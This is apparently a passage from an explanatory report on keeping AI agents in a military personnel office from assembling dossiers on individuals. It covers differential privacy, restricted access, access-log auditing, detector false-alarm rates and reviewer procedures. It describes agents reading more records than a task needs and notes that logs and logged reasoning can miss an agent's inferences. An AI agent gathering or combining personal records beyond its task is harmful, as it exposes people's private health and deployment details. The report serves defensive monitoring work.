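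The largest number can't be below 5, because the three would then add up to less than 15. If it were above 5, the manager would not know which officer it belonged to, so the system would have answered. The manager can therefore work out from the refusal that the largest number is exactly 5 and that each officer took five sick days.

The remedy is for the system to decide whether to answer using only the questions so far and the answers it has already given, not the data itself. After giving the total of 15, it considers every set of three numbers that would fit. If the numbers were 5, 5 and 5, knowing the largest would reveal all three, so the system refuses the second question whatever the real numbers are. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, a simulator that has never seen the database must be able to make the same decisions. If it can, the manager learns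 nothing new about the data from a refusal.

This safety also means more refusals. For example, if the officers had taken 9, 4 and 2 sick days, the system would still refuse to give the largest number, even though doing so would not reveal whose it was.

The check must happen before the agent opens any records, not after the model has read the file and judged whether the answer is too sensitive. A separate filter could reject every question about the reasons for an absence, with the same wording for healthy and sick officers. Error messages and delays must not depend on what a record contains either. For example, an availability program that returns "access restricted" only for people on secret assignments reveals who they are.

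History-based rules are safer in this respect, as long as they use only the list of previous reads. A refusal then reveals what the agent has read about the lieutenant colonel, but nothing about the contents of the next record.

### Differential privacy and named people

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an output can depend on one person's data. As *Auditing Private Prediction* explains, the definition compares two datasets that differ in a single data point. If each person contributes one record, then for any possible output *o* and any two such datasets *S* and *S′*:

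P(*o* from *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*o* from *S′*)

A smaller value of the number ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. When ε is 0.1, no output can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. When ε is 3, an output can be 20 times as likely, which is not much protection.

Systems usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise. Suppose a headquarters wants to know how many of its 4,000 people will be on leave in the first week of August, and the true number is 900. With the privacy parameter ε at 0.1, a standard method changes the count by an average of 10 people, up or down. The planner might see 908, which is accurate enough, and nobody can tell from that number whether a particular sergeant is away.

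A question about a named person is different because the whole answer depends on that person's record. The protection requires the answer to be nearly the same whatever the record contains, while the scheduler needs it to differ. The table compares the two kinds of question, using the most accurate method that the definition allows for a single yes-or-no answer:

| ε | Average error in a count | Chance that "Is this officer free?" gets the right answer |
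|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 people | 52% |
| 1 | 1 person | 73% |
| 3 | 0.3 people | 95% |

At the strongest setting, the answer about the officer is barely better than tossing a coin. If the total ε is fixed, asking about more days makes each answer less accurate, because the ε values of separate answers add up. With a total ε of 1 split evenly across 90 days of one officer's availability, each answer would be right about 50.3% of the time.

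Differential privacy also gives weaker protection to groups. For twelve linguists who leave together, the limit becomes e^(12ε), which is a factor of about 3.3 when ε is 0.1 but more than 160,000 when ε is 1. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about the whole organisation. If a brigade is at half strength for a fortnight, an accurate count will show it, even if each soldier's record is well protected.

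An office should use differential privacy for regular statistics about large groups, and add the noise before the counts reach the agent. Differential privacy doesn't help with tasks like finding a date that suits six officers.

### A leave-and-travel agent with limits

Suppose the headquarters applies these measures to its agent. The availability program replaces direct access to leave, travel and appointment records. It returns only the dates when a registered group is free, for up to three months ahead, and each permission expires when its task ends. For budgeting, the agent gets monthly travel costs by state, without names. It also gets counts of absences for large units, with noise added, and a filter rejects all questions about why anyone is away.

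| Request | What the agent can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Find two days when six officers can attend | Give the dates | Nothing lost if a common date exists |
| Choose a date when nobody's calendar fits | Report that there is none | Say who is away or whose absence could move |
| Explain why the last two dates fell through | Say that the group was not free | Give the names or reasons |
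| Warn a section of nine about clashing absences | Report days when all nine are free | Say how many are away on the other days |
| Forecast next year's travel budget | Use past costs by month and state | Link costs to people, hotels or cities |
| Find travel claims for days on leave | Nothing | Compare the two sets of records |
| Ask which staff seem to be under strain | Nothing | Search absences for signs of trouble |

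Restricting the general agent's access to records removes useful functions, some of which deserve a separate tool. For example, the section's manager could get a fixed warning when more than three of the nine people are away. Finance staff could run a fixed comparison of leave and travel claims, with its own legal basis and a person to check each match. Neither tool would require restoring the general agent's access.

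The lieutenant colonel is now much better protected. The agent can see that the group is never free on certain Thursdays, Fridays and Mondays, but not which of the six officers is unavailable. An organiser who already knows the other five calendars could still identify the lieutenant colonel by elimination. The office can't prevent that without refusing to schedule the meeting.

The twelve linguists are less safe. If somebody registers them as a group, they will have no free days after they leave, which could reveal the date of a secret deployment. The agent has no access to qualifications or destinations, so it can't find the group by itself or tell where it has gone, but a user who already knows the names could learn the date. For people who may deploy secretly, the office needs a rule about who can register them as a group. The same rule should cover many people who won't deploy, so that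 the restriction doesn't identify the team.

Strict limits also encourage people to work around them. A manager who can't find out why a date failed may export the leave calendar and upload it to another agent that has no limits. The office should ask users which refusals get in their way and write new fixed functions for the common ones.

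## Detecting an agent that is assembling a file on one person

Even an agent with limited access will sometimes read several kinds of record about the same person, because some tasks require it and offices make mistakes with permissions. Offices therefore need a way to notice when an agent is assembling a dossier. One way is access-pattern auditing, which means checking logs of who read what, about whom and in what order, for patterns that no single read would show.

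### What the log must record

A log of what people read can be simple. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, studied a hospital records system at the University of Michigan whose log had four main fields: the time, the employee, the patient and a code for the employee's action. An agent's log needs more, because one person gives the instruction, software does the reading, and other agents may do part of the work.

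| Field | Example | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Scheduling agent, session 4471 | Whether software or a person opened the record |
| Person it acts for | A major in the plans office | Who asked |
| Stated task | Find two days for an exercise | Whether the read had a purpose |
| Subject | The lieutenant colonel | Whose records the agent is collecting |
| Record system and fields | Travel: dates, destinations | Whether the agent read more than it needed |
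| Time | 09:14 on Monday | The order and pace of the reads |
| Linked request | Question from another agent | Whether several agents are working on one job |

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a call that an agent makes for a user often looks the same in the log as something the user did directly. A reviewer then can't tell whether a major opened forty travel records by hand or an agent opened them to answer one question. The remedy is a credential with separate identifiers for the person and the particular agent, so that each record system can log both.

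A log can easily leave out the person whose record an agent read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log entry for agents that work together. The entry identifies the overall job, the agent that asked, the agent that answered, the permissions and the outcome, but has no field for that person. A reviewer could tell from such entries which agent called which, but not that every call was about the lieutenant colonel.

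The log should record the people who appear in the search results as well as those named in the request. A search for everyone who travelled to one city in March names nobody, but it may return a single officer.

When agents cooperate, each log entry needs one identifier for the whole job and another for the request that prompted it. Otherwise, when a scheduling agent reads leave records and asks a pay agent about deductions, they will look like two unconnected agents that each read one thing. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an audit record that includes the name, arguments, output, time and policy decision for each tool call, but only part of the chain of requests behind it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns responsibility for keeping the audit trail coherent to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents.

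The agent must also be unable to alter the log. An American certification rule for health-record software, *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information*, offers a usable standard. It requires logging to be on by default and, if logging can be switched off, restricts that ability to a limited set of users. The software must not be able to change or delete entries, and it must detect whether the log has changed.

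### Joining the logs by person

Most organisations keep a separate log for each record system, so the leave office can see who read leave records but not who read travel records. In this invented week, all the agents are working for the same major, and every read is about the lieutenant colonel:

| Day | Agent | Stated task | Record system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Scheduling | Find dates for an exercise | Leave |
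| Monday | Scheduling | Find dates for an exercise | Travel |
| Wednesday | Scheduling | Explain why the last dates fell through | Appointments |
| Thursday | Pay, at the scheduling agent's request | None recorded | Pay deductions |
| Friday | Drafting | Prepare a note on staffing | Assignments |

Each system's log has one entry that nobody would question, but the joined log shows that one major's agents read five kinds of record about one officer in five days.

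Before joining the logs, the office needs a table that converts each system's identifiers to one code per person, since the leave system may use a staff number, the clinic a patient number and the travel system a name. It can then sort the entries by code and time. It should group them by whoever gave the instruction as well as by agent, since one user may have several agents.

According to *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges*, a survey of medical data security, an audit trail should show which patients' records a user opened and which users opened a patient's record. To detect a file being assembled on one person, an office has to combine the two and check which kinds of record one user's agents have opened about that person.

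Email is harder to join by person, because a message has no field for the person it discusses. This method also misses patterns across people, such as the twelve linguists' shared destination. To find those patterns, the office would have to group reads by destination or qualification, and so copy some of the records' contents into the log.

### What to look for

The simplest signal is the number of kinds of record that one user's agents read about one person in a set period, such as 30 days. The office should compare sessions that do the same type of task, because what counts as unusual depends on the work. An agent that helps families move house may need assignment, housing, pay and travel records in every case, while a scheduling agent should rarely need more than three kinds. The office can take its first thresholds from the tests it ran before deployment, but it will find little research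 to guide it. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that tests on real hospital logs are rare and that few researchers have examined how to set a baseline for each role.

Reads that the task doesn't require are more informative than a count of all reads. The office can find them by comparing the log with the list of necessary records it wrote for each task during testing. Zhang and colleagues distinguish several kinds of excess reading, including opening an unrelated file, requesting every field when two would do, and loading a full history when the task concerns only today. In another of their examples, an agent retrieves a list of individual purchases it doesn't need, and the list suggests a pregnancy.

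Agents often read more than they need even when nobody wants a dossier. In that experiment, even the model that did this least did so in 7% of cases. The researchers had put unnecessary sensitive data within reach in every case, so the rate in an office may be lower. But if 7% of 10,000 daily sessions triggered an alarm, reviewers would have 700 to examine each day. An office should first reduce careless reading by narrowing agents' permissions, then look for unexplained reads that concentrate on one person.

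Repeatedly returning to the same person's records is a good sign of personal interest. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 staff at a large medical centre who had opened patients' files without permission. Those who received no warning committed 326 further violations over the seven-month trial, and 313 of these (96%) involved the same patient as their first violation.

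With an agent, the office can also compare how many entries the agent reads on each person within one task. If a request names six officers and the agent reads roughly four entries on each of five but forty on the sixth, the request probably doesn't explain the difference. There may still be an innocent reason; for example, the sixth officer may travel constantly.

### How hospitals look for a reason

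Hospitals have long dealt with this problem. They give staff broad access to records, because keeping a doctor out of a file could harm a patient, and then use audits to find misuse.

Fabbri and LeFevre assumed that most proper reads have a reason recorded elsewhere in the database. When Dr Dave opens a patient's file, their software looks for a chain of entries that leads from the patient back to Dr Dave. The simplest chain is an appointment between the two. In a longer one, the patient has an appointment with Dr Mike, who works in the same department as Dr Dave. An appointment with a doctor who has no connection to Dr Dave does not count, because it does not explain why Dr Dave opened the file.

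They tested this on a week of the Michigan log, which covered about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the files of 124,000 patients. Simple rules explained 90% of the accesses, but most of these were repeats, which counted as explained because the same user had opened the same file before. Appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first accesses. One reason was that the hospital recorded an appointment under the doctor's name, so nothing connected the patient with the nurses who worked with that doctor.

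To fill this gap, Fabbri and LeFevre used the log to identify groups of staff who often opened the same patients' files. If one member of a group had an appointment with a patient, the software counted that as a reason for the others to open the file. With these groups added, the rules explained over 94% of all accesses on the last day of the log. To check that the software did not accept every access, the researchers added an equal number of fake accesses that paired users and patients at random. More than 90% of the first accesses that the group rules explained were real.

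That test was probably too easy, because real snoopers don't choose people at random. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists co-workers, neighbours, relatives and VIPs among the patients whose files trigger alerts. A nurse who opened the file of a colleague being treated in her own department might have a ready-made explanation. Counting every repeat as explained is risky, since it would excuse nearly all the later violations in the medical centre that Jiang and colleagues studied. A personnel office should count a repeat read as explained only if the first read was explained.

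The method is best at reducing the number of reads someone has to review. Even so, if 6% of a week's accesses at the Michigan hospital stayed unexplained, about 270,000 would be left to review.

To explain why an agent read a record, audit software in a personnel office could look for a planning order, an open pay query or a shared chain of command. The agent's stated task also helps, although a task the user typed is weaker evidence than an entry somebody else made, such as an invitation to an exercise. With more data, the software would explain more reads. At Michigan, adding laboratory, medication and radiology records raised the share of first accesses explained by direct links from 13% to 34%. But each added system also gives the audit software more information about everyone that it could combine.

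### Existing monitoring and newer tools

Insider-threat programmes must monitor user activity on classified networks. This monitoring typically captures keystrokes, screens and the files a person opens, so it suits someone working at a computer. If a major types one question to an agent, the monitoring may capture the question but miss the forty records the agent opens on a server. The requirement also does not apply to unclassified networks, which hold many leave and travel records.

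A more relevant rule is AC-23, a control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the standard catalogue for US government systems. It requires organisations to detect and protect against "unauthorized data mining", meaning attempts to find patterns in large sets of data. According to NIST's discussion, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-23*, mining personal data may lead to "unanticipated revelations about individuals", which is a fair description of the mosaic effect.

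AC-23 lets the organisation choose both the techniques and the data they protect. According to CSF Tools' *AC-23*, the control is not in any of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls that agencies start from. myctrl.tools' *AC-23 Data Mining Protection* lists it for the Department of Defense's impact levels 5 and 6 but gives no specific requirements for either. An office could therefore comply with a weak measure. A stronger version would name the leave, travel, pay and appointment systems and specify a joined log with an alarm for each signal. Older guidance, quoted in Crunchy Data's *AC-23*, also suggests limiting the number of queries and notifying staff of unusual ones.

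The word "unauthorized" is hard to apply here, because an agent may have permission for every read. The office should state in advance that permission to read individual records does not include permission to combine them into a profile of someone.

Researchers have also begun to build audit tools specifically for agents. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AudAgent*, describe one that compares an agent's behaviour with a written privacy policy while the agent works:

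1. Several language models translate the policy into rules on what data the agent may collect, why, who may receive it and how long the agent may keep it. The tool keeps the rules that enough of the models agree on.
2. A program on the user's computer inspects the traffic between the agent, its language model and outside tools, and identifies any personal data.
3. The tool compares each use of the data with the rules. It can display a warning or block the action.

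AudAgent also supports composite rules, which produce a warning when several types of data appear in one run. The published example combines a name, a location and an internet address. A personnel office could write a similar rule for leave dates, travel destinations and appointment times, but the rule would need to check that these details belong to the same person and count them across sessions.

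The tool adds about half a second or less to a task, but in two tests of 100 texts each, it found only 75% and 52% of the personal data. Records in labelled columns should be easier, because the labels identify which column contains destinations, but these results are a reason to be cautious about relying on such a tool for email.

AudAgent was also built for a different situation, in which a user's agent might send the user's own data to outsiders, so it warns the user. In a personnel office, the user may be the one who wants the dossier, so the office would have to run the tool centrally and send the warnings to a reviewer. It would also need more precise rules, since AudAgent reduces every purpose to "relevant" or "irrelevant". Zheng complains in RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents* that companies' privacy policies are "often too high level" to check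 properly, and an office rule to "protect personal information" would also be too general to check.

Another tool, *AgentRaft* (2026), tests an agent before it goes into use. It maps how data can pass from one tool to the next, then runs the agent and checks whether the agent exposes more data than the user intended. This could help an office find careless reading early and so reduce false alarms later.

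### Why most alarms are false

Dossiers are presumably rare, so even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an organisation's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and one session is assembling a dossier. A detector catches 95% of dossiers and wrongly flags 1% of other sessions:

- True alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 a day.
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100 a day.

Less than 1% of the alarms are real (0.95 ÷ 100.94). Reviewing every alarm at half an hour each would take about 50 hours a day, more than six full-time jobs. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may well start to dismiss them all.

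Making the detector more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught every dossier, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Halving the rate of false alarms would nearly double that share.

A second check on the flagged sessions works much better. It compares what the agent read with the stated task, and could be a program, another language model or both. If it clears 98% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones, about 2 false alarms and 0.86 true ones remain each day. About 30% of the remaining alarms are real, and reviewing them all takes an hour and a half a day. But the two checks together catch 85.5% of dossiers, compared with 95% for the first check alone.

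The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | Alarms per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 101 | 0.9% |
| Both checks | 2.9 | 30% |
| Both checks, but only one dossier every ten days | 2.1 | 4% |
| Both checks, but the second clears only 80% of false alarms | 21 | 4% |

The last row is quite plausible because the two checks may be wrong in the same cases. An agent that habitually requests every available field could trigger the first check by reading many kinds of record, and fail the second because its task did not need them.

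Hospitals have the same difficulty. Yan and colleagues used data on more than 10 million accesses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which had produced over 26,000 alerts. Only about 0.26% of accesses triggered an alert, but the researchers report that most alerts in practice are false and that organisations usually receive far more than they can investigate.

An office should measure its own detection and false-alarm rates. To measure detection, it could add invented dossier sessions to a copy of the log, as Fabbri and LeFevre did with fake accesses, and count how many the detector finds. Finding 57 out of 60 would give a detection rate of 95%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 99%. To measure false alarms, reviewers can check a random sample of ordinary sessions.

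### What a reviewer does with an alarm

The reviewer should start with the log and keep the records closed. A reviewer who opened the lieutenant colonel's leave, travel and appointment records to see what the agent might have inferred would end up with the same dossier.

The first step is to pause the agent's access to that person's records and preserve the session log and any notes the agent stored. The reviewer then reads the task and the list of records the agent read, and asks the person who gave the instruction why the task needed those records. The answer is worth checking against an independent source, such as the planning order for the exercise. At Vanderbilt Health, opening certain medical records triggers a privacy pop-up and a detailed audit to confirm that the employee has a clinical or service relationship with the patient.

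What happens next depends on the cause:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The task needed the records | Restore access and correct the list of records for that task |
| The agent read more than the task needed | Delete what it stored, narrow its permissions and test it again |
| Somebody wanted a dossier and had no authority to compile one | Send the log to the privacy or security office |
| Nobody can explain the reads | Take the agent offline and investigate a possible intrusion |

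In the last three cases, the privacy office should also decide whether the person in the records needs to be told. Authorised vetting and insider-threat work will trigger the same alerts, because its purpose is to compile a file on one person. Those programmes need their own log and reviewers, so that ordinary reviewers do not learn who is under investigation.

A quick response seems to reduce repeat violations. In Jiang and colleagues' trial, 219 of the 444 staff received an email on the night of the violation saying that the hospital had identified an access with no known work-related purpose. Only 4 of them (2%) committed another violation, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%) who received no email. The hospital took no disciplinary action until the trial was over, so the email alone probably accounts for most of the difference. But the trial covered only one hospital, and one of the three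 researchers worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

An email may stop the major from asking again, but it won't change how the agent behaves. If the agent read too much without being asked to, the office has to change the agent's permissions or instructions.

The warning can also come before the agent reads the record. Yan and colleagues modelled a system that decides, for each suspicious request, whether to warn the user that somebody may investigate it, and later audits a selection of the requests. In simulations based on the Vanderbilt data, the auditor did better with warnings than without. The model counts it as a loss when a warning deters staff who have a good reason to look, but the size of the benefit depends on the values chosen for each outcome. An office could adapt the idea by pausing an agent before it opens a fourth kind of record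 about one person and asking the user for a reason.

Reviewers' decisions can also improve the detector. *Privacy Protection in AI Transformation Environments* describes a company monitoring system that adjusts its thresholds when reviewers judge an alert to be normal work. This reduces false alarms, but after many adjustments the detector may miss real dossiers. The office should retest the detector on the invented sessions whenever a threshold changes.

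### When the log looks normal

An agent can infer a secret from records it read for a proper task. The scheduling agent would leave the same log entries whether or not it inferred the lieutenant colonel's cancer, and those entries would correctly pass the check against the stated task. An office therefore can't treat a month without alarms as evidence that its agent has inferred nothing.

The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. These logs might reveal some of the agent's inferences, but they would also keep a record of them. The logged reasoning also may not include everything that influences the agent's answer.

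Lahjouji and Colaco found that existing safeguards did least to cover inference across a session and leakage through combination. Of the safeguards they surveyed, only information-flow control addressed both. It tracks where data came from and restricts where the data can go. For example, it could keep a summary based on medical appointments away from a promotion board, even if every read behind it was proper.

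Auditing also comes late, since the agent has already read the records by the time an alarm reaches a reviewer. *Auditable Agents* discusses the view that blocking bad actions as they happen matters more. It points out that many failures come from things that change during use, such as tools, outside services and human approvals. An office can't write a blocking rule for a combination it has not foreseen, so it needs auditing as well as blocking. But it should not treat the existence of a log as a reason to give an agent wider access.

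### The joined log is also a dossier

Joining the logs creates a new file on everyone whose records an agent has read. Even without the records' contents, it shows which systems hold something about a person, who asked for it and how often. An entry for a specialist clinic's system could reveal an illness by itself. The task descriptions may reveal more, for example if a manager asked an agent to explain why an officer was always away on Thursdays. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log is a high-value target for this reason. In the United States, a log that staff routinely search by person may be a system of records under the Privacy Act.

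The office can make the log less revealing and still find the pattern. The log should list the fields an agent read but not their values, so it contains the word "destination" but not the city. The office can replace each person's name with a code that is the same in every system, and have a separate office keep the key. The detector can count the kinds of record an agent read for each code, and reviewers need to learn a name only if the second check does not dismiss the alarm. With the rates in the example, they would identify about three people a day.

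No agent should be able to search the joined log, and the office should record every time a person opens it. The office also has to decide how long to keep the entries. Counting reads over 30 days requires keeping entries for at least 30 days, plus time to investigate. A year of entries would reveal a file that somebody assembled slowly, but it would also give an intruder a year of information about everyone in the headquarters.
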